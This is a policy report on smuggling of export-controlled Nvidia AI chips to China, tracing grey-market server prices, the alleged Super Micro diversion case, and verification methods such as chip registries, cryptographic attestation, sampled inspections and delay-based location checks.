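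In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said the chips were installed in data centres abroad and passed an inspection before the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

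The DeepSeek story remains unconfirmed, but the general denial has not held up. In the same week, the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). Over three weeks in the spring of 2026, prosecutors charged six men with smuggling billions of dollars' worth.

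Huang had also argued that Nvidia's 72-chip racks were too big to smuggle. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg News found one in Shanghai in November 2026, a GB300 NVL72 listed by serial number in loan documents. How it got there is unknown.

By April 2026 Nvidia was telling Reuters that unlawful diversion was "a recipe for failure", because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. Nvidia was questioning how well smuggled systems work, without denying that they exist.

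### The price of a B300 server in China

Reporters have tracked the price of one product, a server with eight B300 chips from the Blackwell Ultra line, closely enough to form a series. The United States has never allowed the server's sale to China.

Four industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China (Pan, Mo and Chen, 30 April 2026). The Standard's version of the same report, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, puts the price in late 2025 at about 4 million yuan. In June, several traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million yuan, according to a summary by OODA Loop. The newspaper's figure for October was $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

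Two newspapers published prices for Nvidia B300 servers in late November and early December. At Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market, one trader phoned suppliers and quoted the Washington Post 20 million yuan. Other stalls asked for between $3 million and $3.4 million, a range also given in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks, up from 15 million a few months earlier, according to *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

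The last column of the table divides each Chinese price by the foreign price that the same newspaper or agency gave.

| Date | Original report | Price in China | US or foreign price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Reuters | about 4m yuan | about $500,000 | 1.1–1.2 |
| April 2026 | Reuters | about 7m yuan ($1m) | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Financial Times | over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | about $400,000 | 2.8 |
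| October 2026 | Financial Times | $2.8m | about $600,000 | 4.7 |
| Late November 2026 | Washington Post | $3m–3.4m | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6.8 |
| Late November 2026 | South China Morning Post | about 22m yuan ($3m) | $770,000–1.2m | 2.5–3.9 |

The yuan prices are safer to compare than the dollar prices because news outlets have converted them at rates from about 6.7 to 7.3 yuan to the dollar. That variation is small compared with the change in the Chinese price, which rose more than fivefold in about a year.

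The markup is much less certain, because Nvidia doesn't publish a price and the sources disagree about what the same server costs in the United States. The Washington Post's figure is an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, while the South China Morning Post used third-party listings that varied with the hardware maker. Servers with the same eight chips can differ in memory, storage and networking, and a cloud company that orders thousands pays less for each than someone buying one. Buyers in Huaqiangbei usually want one or a few, so a US listing for a single server may be the fairer comparison. That would put the markup at about 2.5 to 4 times rather than 5 or 6.

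Earlier markups were much smaller or absent. In 2024 the Financial Times found that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, GZERO Media reported. When servers with eight B200 chips first became widely available in China in May 2025, they cost about 4 million yuan, according to Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*. By July the price had fallen to between 3 million and 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the standard price, as DIGITIMES also reported. The falling prices in mid-2025 fit Epoch's estimate that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. That estimate ends before prices rose steeply, so it doesn't cover how much smugglers brought in during 2026.

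### Asking prices and completed sales

All the late-November figures are quotes from traders. Sellers in Huaqiangbei keep the servers in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only to customers who have paid in advance, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the Washington Post's report. Before paying, a visitor can therefore learn the asking price but not whether the server exists or anyone has paid that much.

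Online offers are even weaker evidence. Some of the $3 million advertisements appeared in videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, including one from an account called "Compute Sisters". The New York Post could not verify them, and people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Prices may also be little more than guesses when dealers can't supply the servers. One of the South China Morning Post's resellers had long had no B300 servers to sell or rent, and could offer nothing better than the H200, H100 and A100.

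Completed sales are better documented, but the publicly known ones involve other products. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close links to China's military, bought two H200 chips in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 each. Reuters found the purchase in a record on the university's website, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. The record doesn't show where the supplier got the chips or whether anyone broke US law. The contracts that C4ADS studied, mostly from 2025, averaged about $30,000 a chip. The difference hints that prices have risen, although the C4ADS average may include cheaper models.

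The Shanghai loan is another clue to what Blackwell hardware is worth in China. The company that owned the GB300 rack borrowed 96 million yuan against its equipment. If the rack was the only collateral, the bank lent about 1.3 million yuan for each of the rack's 72 chips. The asking price of 22 million yuan for an eight-chip server works out to 2.75 million yuan a chip. Banks normally lend less than the full value of the collateral, so the loan is compatible with prices well above those of early 2026, but it doesn't confirm the November quotes.

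### What moved the price

Traders and reporters mostly attribute the price rise to shrinking supply. In April, Reuters' sources cited a smuggling crackdown that had reduced supply on the grey market, and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. By June, Chinese customs had also frozen imports of chips that the United States had approved for sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which draws on the Financial Times.

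Other Nvidia products also rose in price at the same time. Servers with the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with AI start-ups, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. Since even old and modest chips became so much more expensive, the likely cause is a general shortage of usable Nvidia hardware rather than particular demand for the B300.

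The US rule that took effect on 19 November can't explain most of the increase, because the B300 server already cost $2.8 million in October. Downing links that price partly to Nvidia's restrictions on renting chips to Chinese customers abroad, which required its cloud partners to keep at least 51% for non-Chinese users. Companies that could no longer rent enough abroad had more reason to buy at home. Traders may also have expected the new rule and raised prices in advance.

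Since the rule, the clearest changes have been in rents and delivery times. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, one reseller told the South China Morning Post, and buyers had to wait several weeks or longer for a server. In the United States, the hourly rent for one B300 fell over roughly the same period, from $7.72 in October to $7.19, according to the price tracker Liquid Compute. A Goldman Sachs specialist cited by Freedom Bunker noticed an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale outside China, as data-centre operators in Southeast Asia tried to reduce their exposure to the new rule.

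Renting also keeps the hardware off a Chinese company's books, which many prefer because they fear US sanctions. In April a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent in China, according to The Standard. At that rate, about three years' rent would have equalled the purchase price at the time, 7 million yuan. At the US rent of late November, $3 million would rent an eight-chip server for about six years, possibly longer than the chips would remain useful. A Chinese company that pays such a price presumably can't rent enough computing power lawfully, or doesn't expect to be able to for long.

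Whether the price can keep rising depends on buyers as well as controls. One trader predicted in November that the servers already in China would run out within two or three months, and that bringing in more would then be very hard. A Huaqiangbei vendor who gave his surname as Wu told the Washington Post that new restrictions push the price up, but that demand becomes very low beyond a certain point.

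## Matching the record to the chip: serial numbers, cryptographic identity, registries and inspections

A trader who can sell a server in Shenzhen for several times its price elsewhere has a strong reason to send it there and keep paperwork that shows it in Malaysia. The paperwork can look correct, so a record of a chip's history is useful only if an inspector can confirm that the chip in the rack is the one in the record. This binding problem affects everything that people track by number, including cars and works of art. It is easier to solve for chips than for most things, because a genuine chip can perform a calculation that a copy cannot.

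### Labels, serial numbers and keys

Printed labels are the least reliable way to match a chip to its record. Server makers put a serial number on the machine and usually another on the box, and warehouse staff scan them. Anyone can copy a label or move it to another machine.

Makers mark a separate serial number on the module that carries the chip. To read it, someone has to open the server and sometimes remove the cooling hardware. A marking is harder to move than a sticker, but counterfeiters of ordinary electronic parts have long known how to erase markings and add new ones.

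A chip's serial number is also stored in its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. An operator can list the numbers of all the chips in a building with a software command, which makes this the cheapest way to take an inventory. But the list passes through the operator's own computers before it reaches the inspector, so a dishonest operator could alter it.

All these identifiers are numbers that anyone who has seen them can repeat. A cryptographic key built into the chip is different because the chip uses the key in calculations without revealing it.

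| Identifier | How an inspector checks it | How the check can fail | Works with the power off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a box or server | By eye or scanner | Someone copies or moves the label | Yes |
| Number marked on the module | By eye, after opening the server | Someone re-marks another module | Yes |
| Number in firmware | With a software command | The operator's software gives a false answer | No |
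| Secret key in the chip | By attestation | Someone extracts the key, or passes the question to a chip elsewhere | No |

### How attestation works

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. It relies on digital signatures, the same technique that lets a web browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. The chip has a pair of matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that can be shared. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check that signature.

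1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip its private key and signs a certificate, a short digital document that ties the matching public key to that particular chip.
2. When an inspector later wants to check the chip, the inspector's computer sends it a challenge: a long random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the signature and the certificate. The reply can also include a signed summary of the firmware the chip is running.
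4. The inspector's computer uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature. It then uses the maker's own public key to check the certificate, and confirms that the maker has not withdrawn it.
5. The inspector looks the chip up in the record.

Each challenge is new, so a cheater can't reuse an old reply. The certificate prevents anyone from passing off a made-up key as Nvidia's.

A valid reply shows that a genuine chip answered, but not that the chip is in the room. A replica could pass the challenge over the internet to the real chip in another country and return its answer. An on-site inspector can rule this out by first disconnecting the server from every outside network. A remote inspector's only clue is how long the reply takes, which is the basis of location verification.

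Attestation also requires the chip to have power, so it can't identify chips in a server that is sealed in a box. It depends on keys staying secret. Someone who extracted one chip's key could impersonate that chip, though the fraud might be detected if the same identity responded from two places. Theft of the key that the maker uses to sign certificates would be far worse, because the thief could create valid identities for any number of fake chips.

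Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation, because attestation takes more time and resources.

### The Super Micro case

Labels are central to the criminal case over Super Micro's servers, which federal prosecutors in Manhattan made public on 19 March 2026. They charged Liaw, a co-founder who was also a director and senior vice president; Steven Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account.

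According to that account, the alleged front company, a Southeast Asian firm known in the indictment as Company-1, claimed to be the end user of the $2.5 billion in servers. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of them went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

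The real servers had allegedly left for China before anyone came to inspect them, and the defendants and their associates allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly removed and reattached labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

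Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The Department of Justice describes the December display as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it worked.

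Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) that Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against Chang or Liaw, who are presumed innocent.

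The company is not a defendant, as it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut notes that the company gave few details, and that an internal investigation in 2024 had found no sign of diversion, although prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then.

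If the allegations are true, the people under inspection controlled both the stickers and the paperwork, so neither checking these nor counting boxes would have exposed the dummies. Switching on a few machines would have exposed them immediately, and attestation would also have caught working servers that carried other servers' labels. But the servers were supposedly in storage, so an inspector had no reason to expect them to be running. To test any, the inspector would have had to unpack them and find a suitable power supply.

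Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the company's representatives against credentials submitted in advance, test that the equipment works, and examine the labels for signs of tampering.

### What a chip registry would record

Attestation identifies a chip, but an inspector also needs to know which chips should be in the building. A chip registry, a database that links each chip's identifier to its owner and declared location, would provide that information, but the United States doesn't have one.

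The idea of a chip registry goes back at least to 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits work from that year by Shavit and by Fist and Grunewald, and describes an international version in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger. Auditors would use it to detect diversion and decide who was liable. The 2024 paper also argues that it would be very hard to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" close to the state of the art, so a registry that began at the known factories would miss few of the best chips. In practice, the registry would cover chips from Nvidia, AMD and other firms within reach of US law, since Huawei has no reason to register its products with a foreign government.

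Later proposals differ mainly in how much they would record. Al Ramiah and colleagues would record each chip's serial number, ownership history and declared use, and every transfer between organisations or across borders. Belfield would track chips until their destruction, and thinks the companies involved are fully capable of reporting this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would collect much of the information by having sellers apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more limited BIS database of serial numbers and owners, which would ideally also cover re-exports.

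A working registry would need an entry for every event that could hide a diversion.

| Event | Who could report it | What the entry must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | Which identity and public key belong to the chip |
| Sale or resale | Both buyer and seller | Who answers for the chip from now on |
| Installation or move | Operator | Which site and server the chip is in |
| Repair | Operator and repairer | Where the faulty chip went, and which chip replaced it |
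| Scrapping | Owner and an independent witness | Whether the chip really is beyond use |

Resale entries need confirmation from both parties, because a seller could otherwise end its responsibility for a chip by naming a buyer that knows nothing about it. The seller should stay responsible until the buyer confirms. Repair entries need a time limit, or a chip could be listed as "away for repair" indefinitely.

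Scrapping calls for the most care because nobody will look for a chip once the registry lists it as destroyed. A false report of scrapping would therefore be an ideal way to hide a sale. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes requiring verified decommissioning of any chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, much as governments require for chemical and nuclear materials.

Access to the data could follow the practice for US export filings, which several agencies can consult but the government keeps from the public for commercial and security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors might also see relevant filings through a secure platform. A second-hand buyer would only need to know that the seller is the chip's registered owner and that nobody has reported it missing.

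### What governments have adopted

BIS once required such record-keeping on a small scale. Under its Data Center Validated End-User programme, approved foreign data centres had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. In the summer of 2026, Avellar and Grunewald cited these requirements as a model for wider inventory rules. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight.

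The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), introduced a different reporting duty as the condition for exempting US-headquartered buyers in the five newly added countries from the licence requirement. Law firms disagree about who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. Either way, the reports could form the start of a registry, though it would cover only the buyers BIS already trusts most.

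Malaysia is planning a broader law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026. The government also wants to know the operators and cloud companies behind each site. Of 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 had begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*.

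The duty will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, and the government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The minister has not said whether operators must list models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect sites. Without serial numbers, the law would give officials only a count of chips. They could compare it with import records, but it would not reveal substituted chips. Electricity figures would not help either, since it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone, according to Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA.

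### Inspections, cameras and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of checking that chips are where they should be. They consider three kinds of violator: well-resourced buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers whose whole business is diversion. A method rated "high" would be hard for all of them to evade. A "medium" method would stop most violators but not the most sophisticated, and a moderately resourced violator could defeat a "low" one. The ratings are based on Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not on tests.

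| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Labour cost; staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Synthetic or staged video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic or staged video |
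| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |

For an on-site inspection, the company first submits its licence, shipping logs, rack map and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips, take photographs stamped with time and place, and file a report. The high rating for inspections makes sense only if inspectors also test the equipment, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared their dummies for this kind of visit. The list of serial numbers also has to come from a source other than the company, which could otherwise leave missing chips off it.

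Monitoring with fixed cameras is a practice borrowed from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras housed in tamper-evident containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald worry mainly about software that could replace a live feed with a convincing fake. They recommend encrypted streams under the auditor's control, cameras authenticated by a built-in certificate, and a second camera pointed at each camera.

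Certified cameras, however, bring back the binding problem, because the certificate identifies the camera but not the equipment in front of it. Genuine footage of good replicas would pass. IAEA-grade cameras are also not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the most suitable commercial model they found records time and location in its footage.

In a video walkthrough, data centre staff carry the camera and the auditor tells them where to go. Unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code, make a fake feed harder to sustain. The auditor could also choose a chip and have staff run a fresh attestation challenge on it while filming it.

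Inspections that concentrate on declared sites can miss activity elsewhere, which is partly why the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. This is less of a problem for chips if a registry covers them from the factory onwards, because an inspector who can't find a registered chip has evidence of a possible violation even without knowing where the chip went.

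Under a system of random return requests, BIS would draw serial numbers from a registry and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established carrier. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. An owner who failed to deliver the chip would face an investigation. Data centres routinely replace faulty chips, and BIS could lend a substitute while it examined the original.

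Handing over a single chip would be harder with the newest hardware. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden is small, using replacement figures for A100s and H100s, which sit on separate modules. In a rack such as the GB200 NVL72, several GPUs share a liquid-cooled tray, so a request for one chip could take the others out of service too. The embassy would need secure storage, staff who could recognise a replica and, to use attestation, a compatible machine in which to power up the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

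### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on a list are missing, and an inspector picks n entries at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that all n are there is (1 − f)^n. Therefore:

probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the recorded chips are missing and an inspector checks for 59 of them at random, the probability of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The number of checks needed to reach the same probability rises quickly as the missing share falls.

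| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Among large sites, size hardly affects the number of checks needed. Fifty-nine checks are about as informative in a data centre with 100,000 chips as in one with 10,000. A very small site needs fewer. If 5 of 100 chips are missing, 45 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing.

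Inspectors can easily misuse the formula, because it assumes that each check is independent. Chips usually disappear by the server, eight at a time, so an inspector who opens eight servers and reads all 64 serial numbers has made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, those checks have a 34% chance of discovering it. Picking 59 chips from across the whole list takes more walking but raises the chance to 95%.

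Errors in the registry cause the opposite problem. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, 59 checks will turn up at least one innocent mismatch about 45% of the time. Inspectors who find such errors at nearly half the sites they visit will soon stop treating a mismatch as a sign of smuggling.

Substituted chips weaken inspections more. Let d be the probability that an inspector who picks a missing chip's entry notices the substitute. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)^n. With perfect checks, d is 1 and the result is the same as before. If inspectors notice only one substitute in ten, the chance of finding the 5% gap with 59 checks falls from 95% to about 26%, and it would take 598 checks to restore it. If they look only at stickers and the stickers are convincing, d is zero and no number of checks will help. In the Super Micro case, nearly all the servers in the warehouse were allegedly dummies,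 so one reliable test of a single server would probably have been enough to reveal the substitution.

The formula also fails if inspection dates are predictable, because it depends on the share of chips missing on the day. An operator with a month's notice may be able to bring chips back or borrow some from another site. The inspector can then check 59 chips, or 5,900, and find nothing wrong. The sample must be unpredictable too, because if the host chooses which racks to show, the inspector learns only that those racks are full. Unannounced visits solve much of this, as do simultaneous visits to sites with the same owner, which make borrowing harder.

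A random sample across a whole country would need no more checks than one at a single large site, but the result would be less useful. Suppose one company has sold all its chips to smugglers and those chips make up 0.5% of the country's total. Fifty-nine return requests would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. BIS would do better to draw separate samples for large sites, new companies and owners with a poor record.

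### Cost, secrecy and refusal

Inspectors are expensive, and BIS has few of them. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short. They therefore propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work. No accreditation scheme exists yet, and the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment illustrates the risk of letting a company choose its own examiner. To reduce that risk, BIS could assign the auditors and repeat a small share of their checks. Sampling also keeps the cost down, since checking 59 serial numbers takes little work even in a very large building.

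Operators also have secrets to protect. Serial numbers reveal almost nothing about what the chips are computing, but a full inventory or rack map would show a competitor how much capacity a company has and how that capacity is arranged. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out in The Straits Times that most operators in Malaysia have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies that only rent out space may not know who uses the chips. Tan wants a secure reporting channel set up first. Individual privacy is a smaller concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only certain chips or large volumes, which would keep individual owners out of the registry.

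Foreign companies may refuse to cooperate, and their governments may not want American officials or auditors in local data centres. A registry that covers re-exports depends on their help, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. The usual reply is that the United States controls the supply of new chips and can make inspections a condition of a licence. In the preamble to its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. This pressure is a strong incentive for a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation, but a weak one for a front company set up to make a few large purchases and disappear. Inspectors would therefore need to reach new buyers early, while some of their orders can still be withheld.

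A central list of valuable chips and their addresses would also attract thieves, smugglers and foreign intelligence services. The largest data centres are hard to hide anyway, but smaller sites could be at risk. The registry could store a code for each site and leave the address with a separate body, so a thief would have to break into both. It could also log every search and give most users only a yes or no answer.

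Altering the records could do more harm than reading them. A smuggler with a corrupt official's password could mark a thousand diverted chips as scrapped, and no random sample would pick them again. The registry should keep every past entry and give copies to several institutions, so that nobody can rewrite a chip's history without creating a mismatch between the copies. This would not stop someone from adding a false new entry, so a report of scrapping also needs a witness from outside the company.

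## Checking where a chip is: location verification and the Chip Security Act

Attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Location verification checks roughly where a working chip is by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, or a substitute for them, on AI chips sent abroad.

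### From reply time to distance

GPS can't verify a chip's location because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have instead focused on delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), set out how this method could work on AI chips.

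1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, starts a clock and sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The regulator or chip maker compares the result with the chip's declared location.

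Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign. If the maker knows that signing always takes at least 4 ms, the server can subtract that time, which lowers the limit to 600 km. Congestion can only delay a reply, so the server can send several challenges and use the fastest result.

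The 200 km per ms figure is for ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per ms, the speed of light in a vacuum. A cautious regulator might use that speed, which would raise the distance limit for a 10 ms round trip to 1,500 km.

### What a server in Johor can conclude

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has one of the largest clusters of data centres in Southeast Asia. Suppose an operator declares that a chip is at a site there, and a landmark server in the state capital, Johor Bahru, sends the chip a challenge. The table gives approximate straight-line distances from the server and the shortest round-trip times possible over ordinary fibre.

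| Possible location of the chip | Distance | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,100 km | 11 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

If the reply takes 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km. That rules out China, Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur, but the chip could still be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Batam rather than in Johor. Telling these places apart would require timing accurate to a fraction of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that. The difference can matter legally because moving a chip from Johor to Singapore is a re-export, which may need its own licence.

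A 12 ms reply still rules out China, but the chip could be in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City. At 30 ms the circle has a radius of 3,000 km and includes both Johor and Shenzhen, so the reply reveals almost nothing about where the chip is. The delay doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled the chip, because a badly routed connection inside Malaysia could also cause it. But a chip that is really in Johor should be able to reply much faster, so the delay is a reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

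A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. To show that a chip was in Shenzhen, a regulator would need a fast reply to a nearby server, such as one in Hong Kong. Whoever held the chip could prevent that by keeping it offline, so in practice the method can confirm a declared location but can't find a hidden chip.

Avellar and Grunewald write that someone could attack the method by slowing the replies to obscure where a chip is, using faster connections to make it seem closer, or taking over a landmark server. Slowing the replies is a poor disguise because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, it produces a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. Faster connections help only up to a point. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs more than 17 ms to travel in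 a straight line from Johor Bahru to Shenzhen and back, so a server that accepts only replies of under 10 ms would reject the chip.

That margin depends on having a server near each declared site. If the closest server were in Tokyo, a chip in Johor would reply too slowly for the server to tell it apart from one in Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmark servers around high-risk countries, together with a registry of declared locations. Neither measure would help against someone who had extracted a chip's secret key.

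### Chips that don't answer

A chip can reply only when it has power, a network connection and the right software. It has none of these in a shipping container or a warehouse, and an operator can switch the chip off at any time. This gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. They import the chips lawfully into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on. Such chips may never respond to a landmark server.

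The method is therefore of little use unless a chip's failure to reply counts as a warning. Each exported chip would need a deadline for its first reply and a maximum interval between later ones. If a chip missed either limit, its owner would have to account for it, and an inspector could ask to see it working.

A shorter deadline would flag missing chips sooner but cause more false alarms. Suppose a million exported chips are subject to the rule and 0.5% of them are offline in a given week because of repairs, network faults or construction delays. With a one-week deadline, up to 5,000 chips a week would set off an alarm, far more than BIS could investigate. A deadline of several months would remove most of these false alarms but would give smugglers months to act.

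The pattern of missing responses would help distinguish hardware failures from possible smuggling. If eight chips stop responding together, they are probably in one broken server. It is much more suspicious if thousands of chips have never responded since a new customer took delivery.

In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly left for China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. A 30-day deadline would probably not have stopped the shipments, but it could have drawn attention to the missing servers by early summer, before the company's auditors inspected the dummies in August. If the front company had replied that the servers were still in storage, an official could have asked it to connect a few chosen at random, which it couldn't have done with dummies.

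### The prototype and the cost

The method has worked in a trial on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, and Transformer reports that its landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. The trial showed that existing chips can sign timed replies without new hardware and that a landmark network can use existing servers. It didn't show how often the system would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

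IAPS estimated that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop. Location verification would also require 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. For $12.5 million, a buyer could get about 25 of Nvidia's B300 servers at a US price of $500,000 each, or four at the late-November asking price in Shenzhen.

These estimates cover only the firmware and the landmark network, not the work of keeping records up to date, questioning owners and visiting sites, which could easily cost more. They also come from an institute that favours the idea and employs Grunewald. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more reserved. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

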